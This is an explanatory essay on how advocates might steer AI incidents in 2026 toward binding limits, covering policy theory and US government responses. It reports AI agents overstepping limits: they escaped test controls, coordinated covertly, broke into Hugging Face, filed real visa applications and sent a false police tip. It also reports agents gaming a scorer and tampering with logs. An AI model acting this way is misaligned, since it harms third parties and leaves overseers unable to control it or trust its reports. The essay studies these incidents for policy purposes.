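# How AI safety advocates could steer a rogue AI incident toward restraint rather than a military buildup

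## What does steering an AI incident toward restraint mean?

Steering an AI incident toward restraint means preparing beforehand so that officials conclude that companies should stop building systems like the one involved until they know how to control them, and turn that conclusion into binding limits. Officials could instead conclude that the systems are powerful, that rivals will soon have them, and that their own country needs better ones first. AI safety organisations try to prevent advanced AI from causing harm on a very large scale, and many of them expect governments to act on the danger only after something has visibly gone wrong. In July 2026, models made by OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which is the earliest disclosure in the list of that summer's incidents in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

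A thought experiment that circulates among safety advocates uses COVID-19 to show how the same evidence could lead governments to either restraint or a buildup. If investigators proved that the virus had escaped from a laboratory, governments might agree to halt gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more lethal or more contagious to study them. Or each government might see how powerful the technology was, speed up its own programme, and keep it secret to avoid embarrassment over the next leak.

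The real pandemic led to neither. Gain-of-function research was continuing largely unhindered in August 2025, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting AI development. The American government seemed inclined to stop funding such research, but the subject had become more politicised and other countries had hardly coordinated at all. Because nobody has proved a leak, the case doesn't test the thought experiment, but it adds a third possibility, that very little happens.

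### Rogue AI, outbreaks and warning shots

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its developer's or operator's control, against their instructions or without their authorisation. Whether an AI is rogue depends more on authorisation than on how frightening its behaviour looks. The US Army wants AI agents (programs that carry out many steps toward a goal on their own) that can enter an adversary's network, copy themselves onto nearby computers and tablets, and then erase themselves, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). An agent that did this on orders would not be rogue unless it also acted against its instructions, for example by entering a water utility's network. Experts have warned that these agents could pass through such civilian networks on the way to a target.

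Calling a system rogue does not excuse the company that made it. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, also heads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up in October 2026 to coordinate AI strategy. Speaking about AI products that hack websites, Clayton said, "If your product does that, you are responsible," as MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reported.

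An outbreak is an event in which rogue AI agents operate on, or spread to, computers they had no permission to use. *Q&A* (2026), by researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American policy institute, counts an event as "loss of control" only if a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the unwanted outcome. It sorts such cases into five levels of severity, and the step from the third to the fourth is where people start to lose the ability to reverse what has happened. A developer who ends an outbreak by switching the agents off may never have lost control in this sense. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis, distinguishes a near miss, in which someone catches an AI system copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), from an escape, in which AI systems operate independently of people with their own money and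 computing power. An outbreak can fall between the two, because agents can do damage on a stranger's machines while their weights stay where the developer put them.

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a much larger danger to come. Investigators determine whether an outbreak took place, but whether it was a warning shot depends on the audience. The essayist Gwern made this point about the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. A reader repeated it in the discussion of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and that one person's warning shot is another's minor bug with an easy patch. So advocates cannot count on the event to persuade anyone. They have to argue that it is evidence of a larger danger, against people who have an interest in treating it as a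 minor bug.

### Five possible responses

"The government responded" can mean very different things. The table separates five responses and gives for each a sign that an outsider could check.

| Response | What it consists of | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training or deployment (restraint) | Binding limits on training, deploying or giving access to more capable AI systems | A law or order that obliges a developer to stop, delay or withhold a system |
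| Reporting and audit duties | An obligation to disclose incidents or to admit independent inspectors | A legal deadline for reports, or an auditor with a right of access |
| Defensive hardening | Better protection of networks and infrastructure, without limits on AI development | Money, patches and security rules for utilities, banks and public agencies |
| Military buildup | More capable AI for armed forces and intelligence agencies, usually with more secrecy | Contract notices, budget lines and orders to field new systems |
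| Normalisation | The public and officials get used to incidents | A later incident of similar size prompts fewer hearings and proposals than an earlier one |

The clearest American example of restraint is a proposed law, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a pause on advanced systems, generally those trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual measure of training computation). Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Neither chamber's bill has become law, so by the test in the table, restraint has not happened yet.

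Reporting duties are easier for a government to accept because it can impose them and still want the technology to advance quickly. In an October interview, Clayton said that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports and that the government should be informed at each step while "not holding people back". A month later, IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* noted that the administration had announced no mandatory duty, although the task force had discussed how to get banks, energy firms and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Such reports would mainly help defenders, so they are close to hardening.

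The Army's programme for self-copying agents, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, shows what a military buildup looks like. Its project page requires an agent that "must operate with minimal human oversight". The programme can't be cited as a result of the summer's outbreaks, because the buildup was already under way when OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. The Army had shown its plans to vendors on June 24 and published its notice to companies on July 16.

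Normalisation is the hardest of the five to observe, since it takes at least two events and a judgement that they were comparable. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a plausible account of how it works. Around 2010, people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI system ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. When models later did such things in laboratory tests, people had a reason to discount each case, such as a contrived set-up or a small fraction of runs, and the next, slightly worse case no longer seemed new. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that advances now come too fast for a casual reader of headlines to tell large ones from small ones.

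A government can respond in several of these ways at once. Emil Michael, vice chair of the task force, briefed it on national standards for incident reporting. As the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, he has also promised to match the speed of the American AI industry. A state could even forbid companies to release a type of agent while its own army builds one. This matters to advocates because one response can remove the demand for another. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* says that anger over an AI-driven cyberattack would most likely turn into demand for AI-driven cyber defence. Officials would have acted, but the training of more capable models would continue as before.

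### Who wants restraint, and how much of it

The organisations that hope to steer an incident toward restraint differ in both their methods and their goals. Protest groups such as PauseAI, which held its second London rally early in 2026, campaign publicly for a pause in AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a policy institute, wants an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI. It expects superintelligence (AI more intelligent than all humans) to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present knowledge. Researchers at IST, another policy institute, instead offer officials a set of warning levels for deciding when to intervene.

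Technical evaluators mostly supply evidence. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Some evaluators also take a position on the law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits for every developer of frontier models (the most capable general models of the day), according to one of its directors in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

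Lobbying groups appeal directly to legislators and tend to ask for measures that a legislature might pass. In September 2026, a coalition that included Encode AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the coalition asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. It called these measures the minimum and did not ask for a halt.

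Some AI companies want limits too, which makes it harder to say who is on which side. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". In the same essay he called for rules that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, and he delayed the first stage of training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks. Even so, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described mounting criticism from a safety community that the company had once counted as its closest ally.

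MIRI's halt and the Sanders–Casar pause would clearly be restraint. Amodei's thresholds would be too if a legislature enacted them, but not if companies adopted them voluntarily, because a company can end its own delay whenever it likes. The coalition's letter is less clear because it depends on what the government standards require. They would be restraint if a developer couldn't train or release a model that fails them, but would restrain developers very little if they only had to publish the result.

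### Why an incident is not enough

The case for preparing in advance relies on a model of policymaking that the American political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He wanted to know why governments take up some subjects and ignore others that look just as serious. He drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's guide to the book.

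*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes the model as three streams that run through a political system at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, the strongest of which are thorough, technically workable and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, pressure from interest groups and shifts in public mood. The streams are separate most of the time, so a solution may go unused for years because nobody in office feels the problem. When the three meet, a policy window opens, a short period in which major change is possible. Someone must then use the window by bringing a ready solution to officials while they are worried and able to act, and Kingdon calls this person or group the policy entrepreneur.

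An outbreak feeds the first stream. It can also move public mood, which belongs to the third, but it does not produce a bill or change who holds office. Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes there and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get past a filibuster but could not survive a veto at present levels of concern, although polling he cites found that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development.

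Even in the first stream, the incident doesn't settle what the problem is. Kingdon's framework, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain, is about ambiguity, meaning situations that people can understand in more than one way. Officials may decide that an outbreak revealed reckless training, weak passwords at the victim's end, or a capability that the armed forces lack. Each diagnosis has its own remedy, and the remedy for a missing military capability was in the policy stream well before the summer. In January 2026 the Department of War launched an AI Acceleration Strategy with seven flagship projects, one of them for AI agents in battle management. Large technology companies are also policy entrepreneurs, and they have more money than any safety group.

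Thomas Birkland studied sudden harmful events of this kind and found that they do not automatically open policy windows. In Signé's summary, the effect depends on circumstances such as how clear the causes and harms are and whether organised groups are ready to mobilise. Critics of Kingdon say his concepts are so flexible that they are hard to test. Advocates can therefore use the model as a list of things to have ready, but not to estimate how likely they are to win.

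Advocates need proposals that a legislator could introduce or an agency could issue within days. Policy windows close when a crisis passes, when the problem seems fixed or when no single alternative emerges, according to Commons Library's *Assessing and opening policy windows*. A software patch can make the problem seem fixed within a week, and a movement split between those who want a halt and those who want an audit law may not agree on one proposal.

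Advocates need relationships with the people who will decide, including security agency officials, who may discuss the incident privately before the public hears of it. Later scholars have split Kingdon's policy window into one for getting a proposal onto the agenda and another for getting it adopted. In the second, party numbers and veto powers matter more than alarm, so an organisation that knows only journalists will be of little use at that stage.

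They also need messages that connect the event to the way companies train and release AI, and present limits as the natural remedy. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) puts framing the problem first among those habits. Some evidence suggests that the choice of frame matters for AI in particular. Schiff's 2024 study, which Signé reviews, found that public attention to AI on social media drew the attention of American policymakers when people were discussing its economic side, but not when they were discussing its ethics. The study predates the outbreaks, and a break-in may come to policymakers' attention in a different way from either topic.

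## How did governments respond to the AI incidents of summer 2026?

The summer of 2026 was a hard test of whether an outbreak leads to restraint. Hundreds of AI agents attacked another company. The public learned of the attack within two weeks, and two members of Congress introduced a bill two days later. By early December the US government had set up two task forces, signed a voluntary agreement with six companies and issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents, but it had not ordered any developer to stop, delay or withhold a system.

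### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a highly capable research model kept for internal use.

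Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent groups, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a repost of the findings by the Argentine university UNDEF. Greenblatt's (2026) own summary adds that the agents spent days trying to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face,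 so the event can reasonably be called an outbreak.

The public record has gaps, partly because OpenAI limited what the outsiders examined. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the company asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day as theirs, August 26, had a wider scope. It showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents had also got into other third parties' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

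OpenAI's diagnosis may matter more than the number of agents to anyone hoping to steer the response. The company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) as of security, and it traced the behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Advocates rarely get such an admission from a developer. The remedy for a security failure is to contain the tests better, but with an alignment failure there is a case for not training a more capable model until somebody understands what went wrong with this one. One of the outside investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last.

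More cases came out over the following months. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but it found the real one when the copy failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, and the police heard of it in early October. IBTimes UK noted that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Officials who responded in August therefore knew about only some of the summer's incidents, and advocates who wait for the full facts before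 speaking may miss the chance to influence policy.

### The push for restraint

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

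Two days is very little time to write a bill with a sponsor from each party, so Lieu and Moran probably had much of it drafted already. Its scope also suggests an earlier draft, since it covers incidents outside structured testing and systems that a company offers to others, whereas the July attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would reach an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A ready draft got the sponsors into the news while people were paying attention, but it fit the July attack poorly. On November 26 the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted a vote before the old Congress ended and had just won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats.

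Pressure from inside the field built more slowly. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called on the industry to slow down and the government to step in. The journalists Sanger and Volz described it as a deliberate echo of Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. That is an awkward model for people who want restraint, because Einstein's letter helped start the American bomb programme.

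In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned publicly. He accused both companies of professing deep concern while speeding toward "superhuman systems that can hack anything". On September 12, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted by MeriTalk. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him.

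Congress seems to have reacted more to the resignation than to the break-in. Lawmakers and aides of both parties told Sanger and Volz that, until that week, many members had paid attention to AI mainly because of public hostility to data centres. After Coxon left, Democrats and some Republicans proposed investigating the companies, and Democrats suggested a select committee on AI. These proposals came seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. This is one newspaper account, and the two long reports on the attack had appeared only a fortnight before, so nobody can cleanly separate their effect from that of Coxon's resignation. Still, a named insider giving up his job is an easier story to follow than 1,200 agents trying to fool a scoring program. It is also easier to attack, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, promptly called the warnings a coordinated media operation.

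Anthropic's voluntary delay in training its next model came only in November, about two months after Amodei's essay. Such a delay can help the case for restraint by showing that a leading developer can slow down and survive, but it can also weaken that case by giving officials a reason not to legislate. President Trump had already used the companies' good behaviour as such a reason. "I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," he told reporters around the time of the White House's agreement with the companies, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

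In November, the Alliance for Secure AI and other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They argued that the companies knew they could not control their systems but kept building stronger ones, and they demanded that the work stop, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'de 5 büyük teknoloji şirketine yapay zekanın güvenlik riskleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

### The White House and the Pentagon

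Early in the summer, before the incidents became public, President Trump signed an order that let developers voluntarily submit new frontier models for a 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz called the scheme "full of loopholes". One loophole was that it left out open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

The first official work after the attack took place in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on August 5 that the White House and the companies were preparing secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while technology firms proposed ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. Because the measures were secret, outsiders could not tell whether they included a promise to hold back a dangerous model or only better passwords.

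On September 10, Trump said he had no concerns about AI leading to human extinction, but worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". A few days later, he told a technology conference by phone that the whole thing was a hoax. IBTimes UK reported that he also said "we have to be careful", but that this did not mean stopping an industry.

Former officials told Sanger and Volz that some people in the administration wanted to do more about safety but did not want to go against the president. Michael Garcia worked on policy until June at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that helps protect civilian networks. He described technology executives calling the president to complain about a possible new policy, which was then changed or dropped. If his account is right, a safety group could persuade every relevant expert at an agency and still fail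 because an executive called the president.

The Pentagon took a firmer position. On September 23, the day Senator Sanders introduced his bill for a pause, its chief digital intelligence officer, Cameron Stanley, responded to the calls for a slowdown. He cited the race with China, and said that the United States had to keep its dominance in AI and that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He also said that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier AI, compared with perhaps 80,000 AI users across the department before the platform existed.

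Six days later, on September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, now officially listed as SpaceX. The administration now uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with the companies instead of regulating them.

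According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities through internal controls, set up teams to do this, work with outside auditors, and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. Trump called the agreement morally binding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* noted that Washington was considering whether to make it legally binding.

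The Accord had no public timetable for its main controls until December 3, when officials met the signatories. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same January date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies must also announce a process for ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", a control clearly linked to the summer's incidents. An auditor who finds that a model does this has no stated power to stop its release.

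### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that its declared purpose was "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect and improve Americans' lives. Clayton linked the two aims, saying that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the other risks (Townhall, *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar*, 2026). Someone who holds this view can take rogue AI seriously and still think a pause is more dangerous than continuing.

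National security officials have a strong position in the group, which also includes officials from other agencies. The three vice chairs are the Pentagon's Emil Michael, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times also lists Vance and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as members, and Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member too.

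Clayton's background may be a better guide to the likely outcome than his present job. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he spent more than two decades at a corporate law firm and then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies disclose to investors. He has pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve as examples for AI. As a former SEC chairman, he will probably think first of disclosure and liability, which fits how the task force has behaved so far.

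The group adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on October 15, and its recommendations are due 120 days later, around February 12, 2027. Under the charter, the group will reportedly consider whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. It will also consider standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. At the meeting, the members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability". According to the White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), they did not discuss any new laws or rules.

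Anthropic's visa applications were the task force's first case. Its leaders said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". According to MeriTalk, Clayton said officials had told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He was treating the developer much as a regulator treats the maker of a faulty product, though nobody on the task force publicly suggested a recall, which such a regulator can also order.

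A day after that first meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and CISA published guidance on what they call a "super intelligence control incident". They define this as an incident in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent, so it places the cause in the AI system itself, as safety advocates always have. The guidance also asks companies to report near misses, and to strengthen their controls before the systems involved resume operation. Taken literally, the second request would mean a small pause after every serious incident, but the guidance is voluntary.

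The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force deals with a different danger, which is people misusing AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the founding memorandum, dated October 13, although the department announced the group only on November 5. The group coordinates AI investigations and court cases across the department, recommends enforcement priorities and acts as the contact point for Clayton's task force. Its purpose is to protect American leadership in AI against misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, and it is also meant to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Todd Blanche, the attorney general, on keeping the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at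 home or abroad", but no bad actor manipulated the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Prosecutors might still find a way to charge a careless developer, but the memorandum describes AI mainly as something valuable that other people might steal or abuse.

Democrats doubted that the Super Intelligence Force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or was a public relations exercise. By early December, the force had issued warnings, held meetings and agreed on dates with the companies, but had published no recommendations.

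### Congress after the midterms

The November 3 elections changed who could act on the incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that later counts gave the Democrats at least 259 House seats. That still leaves them up to 31 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

Congressional oversight will probably come first, because committee chairs can investigate without the president's signature. House Democrats who lead committees have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. From January, Democrats will be able to back such requests with subpoenas. Members of both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and three chairs, including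 Moran. When AI systems malfunction, the caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community to establish the cause and advise Congress on a response. That makes it an obvious place for advocates to take evidence if they want to influence how the next incident is explained.

Stronger proposals have gained supporters but lost some of their bipartisan support. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause on advanced AI to be the Democrats' first priority, and that Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed with her. Trahan has been toughening the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of frontier developers that she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of November, and she may go ahead without him. That would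 please her party, but it would make a veto more likely and harder to override.

The AI measures that came closest to becoming law in these months were three bills to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The bills had nothing to do with rogue agents. On December 3, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to put them into the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

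Safety groups can learn from these chip bills how to use a policy window successfully. The texts had been in preparation for months when a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia, involving suspected Chinese espionage, broke at the end of October. Within about five weeks, the sponsors had secured a place for their measures in a bill that Congress always passes. A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied with White House support to get a similar measure removed from the same package, and had succeeded. Sponsors can therefore use a sudden event to overcome opposition from a rich company and an unwilling administration if their bills are ready and there is a larger bill to attach them to. These sponsors also had an advantage that advocates of a pause on American developers would lack, because their measures restrict a foreign rival.

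### Where the responses fall on the scale

| Response | Place on the scale | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Restraint, proposed only | Both would bind developers, and neither has become law |
| Anthropic's training delay | Outside the scale | A company chose it and can end it |
| Confidential work between the White House and companies | Impossible to place | Outsiders cannot check what it contains |
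| White House Accord | Reporting and audit, without the duty | Companies promise audits, but no law obliges them to admit an auditor |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Reporting, partly hardening | It covers reports, logs and stronger controls, all voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Reporting and hardening so far | It demands disclosure and remedies but has set no limits on development |
| Justice Department task force | Closest to hardening | It aims to protect AI against misuse by people |
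| GenAI.mil and the Army's self-copying agents | Military buildup | The armed forces are putting more capable AI into use or ordering it |
| Chip curbs in the defence bill | None of the five | They would bind, but they hold back a rival and leave American training alone |

The table does not include normalisation, and there is little evidence on it. The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were far smaller than the July attack, yet they drew a quicker public reprimand from the government. This may be partly because a newly created task force had little else to do yet.

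### What the incidents caused

A military AI buildup was already under way before the incidents of summer 2026, and a very public outbreak did not slow it. The Pentagon's AI strategy and the Army's programme for self-copying agents are both older than the first disclosure, so the summer's events are not evidence that an outbreak leads to a buildup. Congress was also already arguing about limits on military AI. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that in June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the defence bill to keep humans in charge of lethal force. The incidents may have strengthened the Pentagon's case in private, but Stanley's public argument would have been the same without them.

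The evidence that the incidents influenced policy is strongest for incident reporting. Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reports, and the government's guidance on control incidents describes almost exactly what happened. It is less clear why the task force was created. CNN said it was formed in the wake of the rogue-agent episodes, while Trump presented it as a follow-up to the Accord, and both accounts could be true.

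On the side of restraint, the timing of the AI Kill Switch Act makes its link to the July incidents hard to doubt, even if the draft was older. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft from June, before those incidents. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI decided few votes outside certain local races, although the election result will matter a great deal for AI. The late-November calls for a pause responded to a warning by Meta's AI chief that superintelligence was arriving, as Common Dreams reported, rather than to the July incidents.

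Governments may have set no binding limits because the advocates were not ready. The leading bill might not have covered the incident, and they had no champion whom the president would listen to. If so, better preparation could change the result next time. Or perhaps no amount of preparation would have worked while Trump thought the danger was a hoax and his party held both chambers. The chip bills are some evidence against this second explanation, since they show that Congress did advance binding AI legislation in the same months, but their sponsors had China as an opponent. The new Congress will be a better test because Trump's party will no longer hold both chambers, though he can still veto bills.

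## What decides whether an alarming event leads to limits or to arms?

The new Congress may be friendlier to limits on AI, but its members will still have to decide how to interpret the next outbreak. Researchers have tried to work out beforehand which alarming events prompt governments to act. The 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong that separated a near miss from an escape has eight criteria for judging a possible warning shot. It was written by supporters of MIRI's call for a halt. Ben Norman, who writes about AI governance, studied past disasters to find the conditions under which countries signed agreements afterwards.

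### Eight criteria for a warning shot

The LessWrong authors set a high bar. In their sense, a warning shot succeeds only if it leads to action that would head off the danger from superintelligence, so hearings and voluntary accords wouldn't count. They judge events on eight points:

- Likely: present knowledge gives reason to expect such an event.
- Timely: it happens while governments can still prevent the larger danger.
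- Visceral: people notice it and feel it.
- Sudden: it happens fast enough that people don't slowly get used to it.
- Unexpected: it goes well beyond what observers thought plausible, since nobody revises their beliefs over something they predicted.
- Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused it, whether or not it did.
- Producing backlash: it turns people against further AI development.
- Response available: a worked-out policy exists and has well-placed advocates, and ideally officials have already tried the easier policies and seen them fail.

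For several kinds of event, the paper marks each criterion except the last as a pass, a fail or uncertain. It omits the last because that criterion depends on how well advocates have prepared, and hardly at all on the event.

Events that do well on some points tend to do badly on others. A pandemic made with AI help would be visceral and sudden, but few people might ever connect it with AI. Scientists still dispute where the 1918 flu began, and a pathogen needn't show any trace of the software that helped design it. A severe pandemic could also keep governments busy for years while AI companies carried on almost undisturbed.

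AI's part in a cyberattack is easier to detect. In a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the attackers' code changed so quickly that it was clear an AI system was helping to write it. But such attacks no longer surprise people.

How strongly people react to an attack has little to do with how sophisticated it is. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for fuel, and the White House got involved. To predict how people will react to a rogue AI incident, advocates should therefore first ask what ordinary people had to go without.

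### Why backlash sets the direction

Most of the criteria concern whether people will notice an event and act on it, but backlash concerns which way they will act. An event could meet every other criterion and still lead to a larger AI programme, because the same demonstration can make people both fear a technology and want it.

The LessWrong article predicts that military events will not lead to limits. The US military has used Maven, a system that analyses data to find targets, for several years. Image recognition made targeting ten times faster, and language models made it another five times faster. Commanders who see such gains, and no obvious harm to their own side, have little reason to turn against AI. If a rival caught up, they would want to pull ahead again.

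Much the same would happen if AI systems wrote software that let one drone beat ten. Only governments that had fallen behind would want limits, and only if their intelligence services could tell them how far behind they were. Armed robots frighten people more, but Ukraine's General Staff credits robotic platforms with reducing casualties by up to 30 percent. People who see machines destroyed instead of soldiers killed will probably want their own army to have such machines.

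Similarly, cyberattacks fail to lead to limits because the remedy appears to be more AI. In 2025 attackers used Anthropic's coding agent to carry out most of a hacking campaign automatically. Anthropic responded that the same abilities made its model crucial for defence. If Anyone Builds It describes how AI companies could make a similar argument after a hypothetical terrorist attack with an AI-designed disease. They could say that the real danger was always AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better system for stopping pandemics. It presents this problem as hard to avoid, because any AI disaster that people survive will almost certainly involve a system much weaker than a superintelligence, so the measures that follow may have little to do with superintelligence.

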